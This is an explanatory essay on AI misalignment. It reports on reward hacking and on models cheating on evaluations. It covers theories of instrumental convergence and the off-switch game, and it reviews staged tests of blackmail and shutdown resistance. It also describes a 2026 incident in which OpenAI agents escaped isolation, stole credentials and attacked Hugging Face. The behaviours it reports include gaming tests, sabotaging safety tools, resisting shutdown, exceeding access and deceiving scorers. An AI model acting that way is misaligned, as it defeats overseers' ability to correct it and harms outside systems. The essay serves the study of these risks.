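Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes one unintended goal especially likely: satisfying the grader instead of doing the job. A model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the attempts. Training then makes whatever produced the high scores more common. If the grader were perfect, a model that tried to do the job and a model that tried to satisfy the grader would score equally well, but real graders have flaws. Suppose the grader accepts any program that passes its tests. On a problem too hard for the model to solve honestly, only an attempt that tricks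 the tests will get a high score, and training will reinforce the trick. If this happens often enough, the model may acquire a general tendency to look for whatever the grader will accept.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Højmark and colleagues distinguish it from reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can reward hack from narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

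To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy tends to write in the style the grader prefers in its own documents, the model is following the grader. The researchers applied this test to successive versions of a model from a training run for OpenAI's o3. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often, while their response to other authorities changed little. In tests of honesty, beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on the late version's willingness to break a promise to a supervisor than on the early version's.

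They also checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had deliberately trained to hack rewards. On one feature of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for this model, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these results show the effects of reward training alone, not how the released product behaves.

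### What cheating teaches

Released models cheat too. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to measure time horizons. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

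The cheating made it impossible to say how capable the model was. If METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40). If it discarded those attempts, the figure was 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and if it counted them as successes, more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks, which implies that the model cheated on every attempt at those tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

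METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that the model has cheated in some cases. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, since this suggested that the company would also detect worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had a right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR said that the review changed none of its conclusions.

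Cheating on a programming test does little harm in itself, but a model that learns to cheat may also learn worse behavior. Anthropic published a study of this in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary bad actors and pretend to share its makers' aims, though nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training to make it behave well worked in conversation but not in programming.

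The researchers prevented most of this by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method they call inoculation prompting. Strict warnings against cheating made the wider misbehaviour worse. This is probably because a model that cheats despite a prohibition learns to break rules more generally, whereas cheating with permission breaks no rule.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result outside Anthropic, using Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests that a correct program would fail, and hints about ways to cheat, such as making the program exit before the tests ran. In every run where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost all the time by the end. The researchers then tested it in other situations, including one where an AI trading assistant could get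 its role expanded by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale where higher scores mean more misbehaviour. Models that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny report that another outside team, Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested, so the remedy is less well established than the problem.

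Both experiments gave the model hints about how to cheat, which a company would not do in normal training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic conditions. They trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing those systems as real. A version of the model from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking may have contributed to real intrusions by AI agents in 2026.

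In tests without a clear grader or any reward for misbehaving, however, the model behaved well, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the task at hand. Its misbehaviour was therefore narrower than in the 2025 study, where the model sabotaged safety work, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. A model that pursues only a high score on its current task has no obvious reason to keep seeking power once the task is over. But it may do great damage before then, and because it behaves well in ordinary tests, its makers may not discover the problem until the damage is done.

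### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

The psychologist Steven Pinker credits Wiener with an early warning about value alignment, the problem of giving machines goals that match ours, but he has long thought the fear of a runaway machine confused. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would hardly misunderstand what people had asked of it. The usual example of a runaway machine is one that makes paperclips and turns everything into them, including people. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls a system that pursued one goal while oblivious to all others "artificially stupid" and says that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and give it power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has similarly argued that a program able to subvert human society would have to understand the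 problems it was causing.

Russell accepts that the machine might understand, but answers that it would not count those problems as problems, because whatever its makers left out of its goal is "none of its concern". The same reply applies to Pinker, since a machine could know what people want without wanting it too. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares the situation to that of ants whose colony lies in the path of a new suburb. The builders may know that the ants are there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that superintelligence could destroy humanity, has added a note to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to correct readers who thought he expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand human values. He writes that his point was about how much people would have to get a machine to value.

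Pinker's own account of intelligence supports this reply. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and added that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". He was arguing against the idea that clever machines would crave power. But if goals are extraneous to intelligence, so is the goal of doing what people mean, and a machine will not acquire that goal merely by becoming cleverer.

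Pinker's other claim, that nobody would build such a machine, is harder to dismiss. In a letter published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he complained that Russell imagines a technology without obvious safeguards and then points out that it must have safeguards. No company would order a machine that cared only about paperclips, but a machine can acquire tendencies that nobody ordered. OpenAI released a model that cheats on its tests, a tendency that arose in training without anyone designing it. Russell has also pointed out that a culture of safety consists of people who look for possible failures and try to prevent them. On that view, warnings like his are part of the safety culture Pinker is counting on.

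### What language models change

Wiener's examples depend on a machine that takes its instructions literally, which language models mostly don't do. Someone who asks a language model for a way to raise £200 does not need to add that nobody's son should die. The model has learned this from human writing, along with much of what people leave unstated when they make a contract. Russell wrote in 2016 that machines could learn about human values from the vast written and filmed record of what people do and how others react.

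A badly stated goal is much less of a problem when engineers can give instructions in ordinary words and have a second model judge whether the result is what a reasonable person would have meant. That judgement is a far better proxy than a count of bottles or clicks, but if engineers train a model on it, they will reward whatever convinces the second model, whether or not it is what they meant.

Better understanding does much less to prevent a model from learning the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a random odd number, next to a stray piece of text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model understood the request but reasoned that it should give an even number, and it answered 4. The model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained also understood that it was attacking systems it took to be real.

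Expressing the right beliefs also does not seem to be enough to keep a model from becoming misaligned. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, arguing that it helps developers find flaws. The model then expressed this view when questioned, applied it to related tasks and kept to it when challenged. If permission works by changing what cheating means to the model, these documents should have worked too. After the same reward training, however, the model was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. The documents had already raised one of the three measures before the reward training, but the difference remained when the researchers left that measure out.

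Documents of this kind did influence later learning when they taught the model something new, such as a connection between reward hacking and a particular ethical view. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed in the first case because they had to undo a connection the model had already made between cheating and bad conduct. They tested one model at one scale, so this may not hold for larger models. The finding bears on the results from OpenAI and Apollo, which also depend on training on invented documents. The OpenAI and Apollo tests of coding style should be fairly safe from this problem, since a fictional grader's taste in code is new to the model, but their tests of honesty are less so because the model already has many associations with honesty.

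A model's grasp of human meanings can make it behave better or worse. In the two experiments where permission to cheat helped, the models cheated with or without it, but the wider misconduct appeared mainly in those that had no permission. A program that knew nothing of what people think about cheating could hardly have responded to permission in this way, and it probably would not have gone from cheating on tests to framing colleagues.

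Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model to cheat, and as far as they could tell, it pursued only the reward for its current task. A takeover would seem to require goals that last longer and cover more of the world. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow, because every leading company is increasing its use of reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Companies are also giving agents longer tasks, and an agent seeking a high score on a months-long project has far more to gain from controlling its surroundings than one that has to pass a programming test.

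## Why a capable machine might resist correction

A machine with the wrong purpose would do limited damage if people could switch it off and repair it, as they can with ordinary machines. The third step of the argument therefore needs a reason why a capable machine would resist correction when its makers never intended it to.

### Why almost any goal favours staying in operation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the reason that most writers still use. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a machine with a harmless goal, such as playing chess, would behave harmfully unless its designers took care to prevent it. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so if it picks whatever action leads to the most good chess, and can foresee that someone is about to switch it off, it will try to stop them. It has a reason to acquire extra computers, because they would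 improve its play. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal to playing draughts, because it would then play less chess.

A robot needs only a goal and some foresight to resist correction, not malice or a fear of death. Omohundro recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew followed the reasoning easily, while some audience members had stood up, red in the face, and shouted objections.

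Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any further goal. He discussed five: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. He reasoned that people could expect many intelligent agents to pursue these goals, even without knowing the agents' final goals.

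Keeping one's goals is the most important of the five for correction. Bostrom pointed out that software can copy itself exactly, so a program may have little reason to protect any one copy if another will pursue the same goal. A machine might therefore accept being switched off every night but still resist retraining, because retraining could leave nothing pursuing its old goal. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals, for example by coming to value keeping promises as an end in itself, so that partners who could inspect its goals would trust it enough to deal with it.

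Giving the machine a modest goal may not help. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal was to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32, and then check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the machine would continue as long as it gave no weight to the resources it used and had nothing better to do. A machine that gave even slight weight to the electricity it used would soon stop.

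All of this assumes that the machine pursues its goal consistently, and Omohundro argued that it would. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro thought that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. Bostrom was less sure, since an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. Training by reward may produce a collection of habits, and the chess robot's reasoning applies to them only to the extent that they work together toward a goal.

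### Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Facebook, and Pinker both hold that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. They argue that people crave power because their ancestors competed with one another, and machines have no such ancestry. On this view, a machine would resist the off switch only if someone programmed it to value its own survival. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites both men for the possibility that the worry comes from anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human motives into things that lack them.

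Russell argues that a machine cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off. In Scientific American he imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its off switch, and this incentive follows from the task rather than being innate or added by its makers.

Much of this dispute disappears once one separates wanting power for its own sake from wanting it as a means. LeCun and Pinker deny that a machine would want power for its own sake, and Russell's robot doesn't want it for that reason. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody says that people have a drive to file tax returns, though most file them because failing to do so would interfere with almost everything else they want.

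The reply does not show that every task creates a dangerous incentive. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own intelligence would only delay the milk. Russell's coffee robot is in the same position unless it expects someone to interfere and can prevent this quickly enough to justify the delay. People who fear takeover are thinking of machines with much longer tasks, where interference is more likely and a delay at the start matters little.

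### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy was a machine that is uncertain what people value. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, tested the idea in a simple mathematical model. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it does not know how good a particular action would be for her. It can act at once without consulting her. It can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

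Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.2 to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the human knows which case is true and never errs, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by its own standards if it leaves the switch alone, because her decision provides information about what she wants.

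Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. She allows the good action less often and sometimes allows the bad one, so deferring is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. A robot that thought she erred more often than that would act without asking, and sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not be able to switch the car off.

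The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the less human error it will tolerate:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain of its goal, as in the last row, gains nothing by deferring. Even a perfect human could only agree with it, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting. A robot that was wrongly certain a harmful action was good would do the same calculation and bypass the switch when people most needed it.

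This is a problem for Russell's proposal because the machine is supposed to learn what people value. As it learns, it becomes less uncertain and less tolerant of human error. People will probably also make more mistakes about its plans as those plans become harder to understand. The incentive to defer may therefore be weakest in the most capable machines. That would be acceptable if their confidence were always justified, but people would have trouble telling when it was.

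Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful to its owner, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also made the optimistic assumption that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called the model's assumptions typically unrealistic and worked out what the robot would do for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

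In the original game, the robot can learn what the human values only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. In the example, if the human errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 6.8. If the robot could find out the right answer on its own for a penalty of 1, doing so would be worth 7, so it would prefer that to deferring.

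The most demanding assumption is that the robot aims at the human's good. A robot that sought only a high score from a grader would learn nothing relevant to its goal from the human's decision to switch it off, so it would gain nothing by deferring to her rather than taking the better of its other two choices. The game shows why a machine with the right aim and incomplete knowledge would accept correction, but not how to give a machine that aim.

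Soares and colleagues had tried another approach in 2015, adjusting a machine's goal so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach produced at best a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that resisting correction serves almost any goal. One way to test this claim is to count the goals for which it holds, and Turner and colleagues did so in a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probability of moving to each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as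 much reward as possible over time.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state, such as being switched off, can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one and can expect 2/3.

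The same reasoning shows why most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up in any of 100 permanent states, one of which is off. A patient agent will head for the state with the highest reward. If the rewards are assigned at random, that state is "off" for only one reward function in 100. The agent avoids shutdown under the other 99, even though none of them gives special value to survival.

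The theorems generalise this. Suppose one action leaves open a copy of all the futures that another action does, with the same structure but different states, plus some others. Then for most reward functions, the action that leaves more futures open is optimal. Turner and colleagues show that this condition holds in many environments where someone can shut the agent down. They conclude that the tendency comes from the structure of the environment, not from anthropomorphism.

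These results assume an agent that always finds the best policy, and they depend on how far ahead it looks. In the paper's main example, an agent that counts only its next reward is equally likely to take the action that leads to more options or the one that leads to fewer. "Most reward functions" is a count of possible goals, not a measure of how often training would produce them. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power, and they leave it to later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to the ones machines learn.

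*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that decision-makers act optimally. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The paper shows that a wide range of decision procedures are retargetable, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, and that they also tend to seek power.

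The counting is harder to defend, because companies do not choose goals at random. Reward functions that favour stopping on command may be rare, but engineers can aim for one. Even when they miss, the result isn't random. The game-playing program that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin had learned something closely tied to its reward. If training goes wrong, the theorems give some reason to expect goals that favour staying in operation, but they don't show how likely that failure is.

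### What the critics leave standing

Gallow also supposes that a superintelligent machine's desires are random, but concludes that the machine is as likely to prefer any one-off action as any alternative to it. This is because Gallow lets the machine have desires about the whole course of events, including its own choices, whereas in the model that Turner and colleagues use, rewards depend on the states the agent reaches. For example, a machine that calculates the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn people into raw material.

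Gallow finds that, over a series of decisions, a machine with random desires leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources, and he uses Russian roulette to show why having more choices is not the same as surviving. In his example, a safe option ends the game, while a player who pulls the trigger and lives gets to choose again. All else being equal, the machine is more likely to pull the trigger, because more of the possible plans include doing so.

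The tendency relevant to correction is a machine's tendency to keep its desires. A machine that keeps its current desires can later choose the outcome it now prefers, but if it lets someone change them, its new desires will determine what it chooses. Gallow accepts that a machine may therefore be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires. But he stresses that an action can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely, and that people may help satisfy a machine's desires as well as threaten them. He concludes that these tendencies don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

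Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author reject even this tendency in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Roughly, one can fault an agent for neglecting a goal it has, but not for neglecting one it has given up. They may be right about what rationality requires, but one can predict that a machine will tend to preserve its goals without assuming that rationality requires it to. If a chess robot ranks possible futures by how much chess they contain, it will rank a future in which someone retrains it low, whether or not accepting the retraining would be irrational.

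A more damaging objection is that an agent may not pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) applies the same point to machines. Agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice all the others for one. Anyone who predicts a takeover must therefore show that machines would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) rests on the hypothesis that capable agents that plan strategically will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, but an agent can have such an incentive and still have stronger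 reasons not to act on it.

This objection is strongest against the claim that machines would take over by default. Resisting correction could take much less, perhaps only a misleading answer to an engineer or a hidden copy of a file. A machine with many goals could do either without sacrificing much, and a concern for honesty or obedience would stop it only if that concern were strong.

"Almost any goal" was therefore too strong, but a narrower argument still holds. A machine has a reason to resist correction if it plans ahead, has a goal that extends beyond its present task, expects correction to frustrate that goal and would lose little by resisting. A model that seeks only a high score has no goal beyond its current task, though it may resist an interruption before it gets the score. Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Counting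 possible goals cannot show how well engineers can counteract these drives in the machines they train, so researchers have begun to test models by telling them they are about to be shut down.

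## What tests and incidents show about present systems

Most of what researchers know about whether AI models deceive people or resist shutdown comes from watching how models behave in invented situations. Incidents that nobody staged provide a different kind of evidence. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems while companies were testing them.

### How good the laboratory evidence is

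*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the laboratory evidence in October. Three of its six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The reviewers listed eight properties that are treated as important in published accounts of how an AI system might escape control. One is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. The team then chose 19 studies from existing surveys and from online searches up to August 2025, favouring influential studies that addressed loss of control directly and leaving out most blog posts and tests of a single model.

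Three of the authors separately rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating was used. A single "insufficient" made a study's finding speculative. Otherwise, the finding counted as weak evidence for or against the property if most ratings were "proceed with caution", and as strong evidence if most were "reasonable". Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. The table also shows the judgements Uuk and colleagues think a stricter or more lenient grader might have reached.

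| Property | Assessments | Stricter grader | Actual judgement | More lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting independently | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself to other computers | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing a goal mislearned in training | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
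| Reward hacking | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that there is some evidence for it but that this evidence has serious flaws, not that loss of control is unlikely. They rated none of the 19 studies "reasonable" on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous properties could get that rating, presumably because a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape might let it escape. They also acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards striking results, which attract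 more attention than null results. Even with that bias, the selection produced no strong evidence of danger.

The models in these studies date from mid-2025 at the latest, and the judgement on situational awareness is probably the most outdated. It rests largely on a study in which models failed tests of what they knew about their own situation. But in July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents looked up the published description of the test they were taking and planned around their guess at its grading rules.

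### Blackmail and shutdown in staged settings

One of the 19 studies drew wide attention in 2025 for an episode that Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude 4 access to invented company emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 leading models in staged crises, and Uuk and colleagues count the results as weak evidence that models can act independently, deceive people and try to preserve themselves.

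The behaviour has other possible explanations. Some models justified their actions by citing the good of the company rather than their own survival. The scenario also made harm the only way to protect the goal the researchers had given the model, so a model merely solving the problem would behave the same way as one trying to survive. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, point out that the experimenters admitted this in their supplementary material. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in such a scenario to an actor playing a gangster, whose violence on stage does not predict what he will do at home.

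The comparison with an actor counts against treating the blackmail as evidence of the model's goals, but it is less reassuring about what a model might do. An actor knows that nobody gets hurt, whereas a model connected to a real mailbox would send real threats even if it were only playing a part. The study can't show how often ordinary office work would lead a model to play that part. The experimenters thought their artificial setting might have led them to underestimate the behaviour.

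Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test of resistance to shutdown. As Thorstad reports, they asked 13 leading models to solve a list of mathematics problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they told the model that using the command again would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

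Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate only to 67 per cent, but telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered the rate to 2 per cent.

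Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then found that some of the remaining resistance came from confusion. A model that has agreed to let a shutdown happen may not realise that asking for the next problem is how it allows the shutdown. When they explained this to three leading models, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

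If the models were protecting themselves, learning that they were about to be wiped and replaced should have made them resist more. They were more probably trying to finish the problems and treated the shutdown notice as an interruption. The experiment therefore gives little sign of a strong drive to survive. This doesn't refute Omohundro, whose chess robot also resists for the sake of its task. A machine whose only goal was the task might even favor being replaced by a more capable one.

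Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. He denies that this supports the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. Nothing harmful depended on the mathematics problems, the study used only one kind of task, and one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance under clear instructions. He is right that much more evidence is needed to extend the findings from an unfinished problem set to a catastrophe. The results still matter for ordinary safety, because people often give unclear instructions, and the most capable models tended to keep working when they received them.

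### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues think research on deceptive AI repeats the errors of earlier attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on seeing a swan for the first time she signed "water bird". By 1978 many researchers believed they were close to talking with other species. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs, and he suspected that Nim had mainly learned that a flurry of signs brought food or tickling.

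Summerfield and colleagues also argue that researchers on AI deception rely too much on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 is said to have hired a worker online and tricked him into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, but a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing. In a study of chess, the experimenters counted a model's unexpected moves as hacking, though these might simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the same study's finding that o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games.

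Many of the studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, the experimenters told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, then presented the models' compliance as a warning that models might hide their abilities. An obedient model would behave the same way. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether models waver as much between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend as they do over shutdown. If so, wavering over shutdown is little evidence of a wish to survive. They add that most of the papers come from a small community that already expected dangerous AI, and that in mid-2025 they could find no formal peer review for any of the main studies they discussed.

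These critics do not conclude that deceptive AI is impossible or even unlikely, and they ask for better experiments because they take the danger seriously. The DeepMind test is a good example of what they want, because researchers changed one feature of the instructions and checked whether the behaviour changed too. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with two copies of a model, trained on opposite sets of invented documents, also meets this standard better than most. The critique is strongest against claims about what models intend. The events of July 2026 changed the debate because the critique does not explain away behaviour that occurs without a script.

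### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but had not applied the safeguards that protect its released products. The agents bypassed both forms of isolation and set up a shared message board. Between 10 and 13 July they used it to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

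The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public collection. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own networks and by 19 July had administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were not affected, though The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet.

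Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task in the test.

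They carried on because some had read the published paper on the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared equipment and credentials. OpenAI concludes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

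This was reward hacking on a scale nobody had recorded before, and the agents' aim was a test result. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, but the investigators found that they mostly seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer and rarely humans.

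Other parts of the record are harder to explain as simple cheating. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is the clearest case so far, outside an experiment, of the resource-gathering that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. This fits Bostrom's point that a program can give up one copy of itself if others pursue the same goal, even though it is the opposite of self-preservation.

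Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, but reasoned that it still needed the solution. Another held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent messaged it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of some data to ask for access, another rejected the plan. Some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private files. Training had given the agents some scruples, but too few agents acted on them to stop the attack.

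### What caused it, and how much anyone knows

OpenAI blames the incident on reward hacking, unauthorised communication, agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals, and persistence at tasks that seemed impossible. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that drove the attack also did an unusually large amount of reasoning on their tasks. As in the shutdown experiments, the models kept working when a sensible person would have stopped or asked for help.

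OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of these attempts, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods later.

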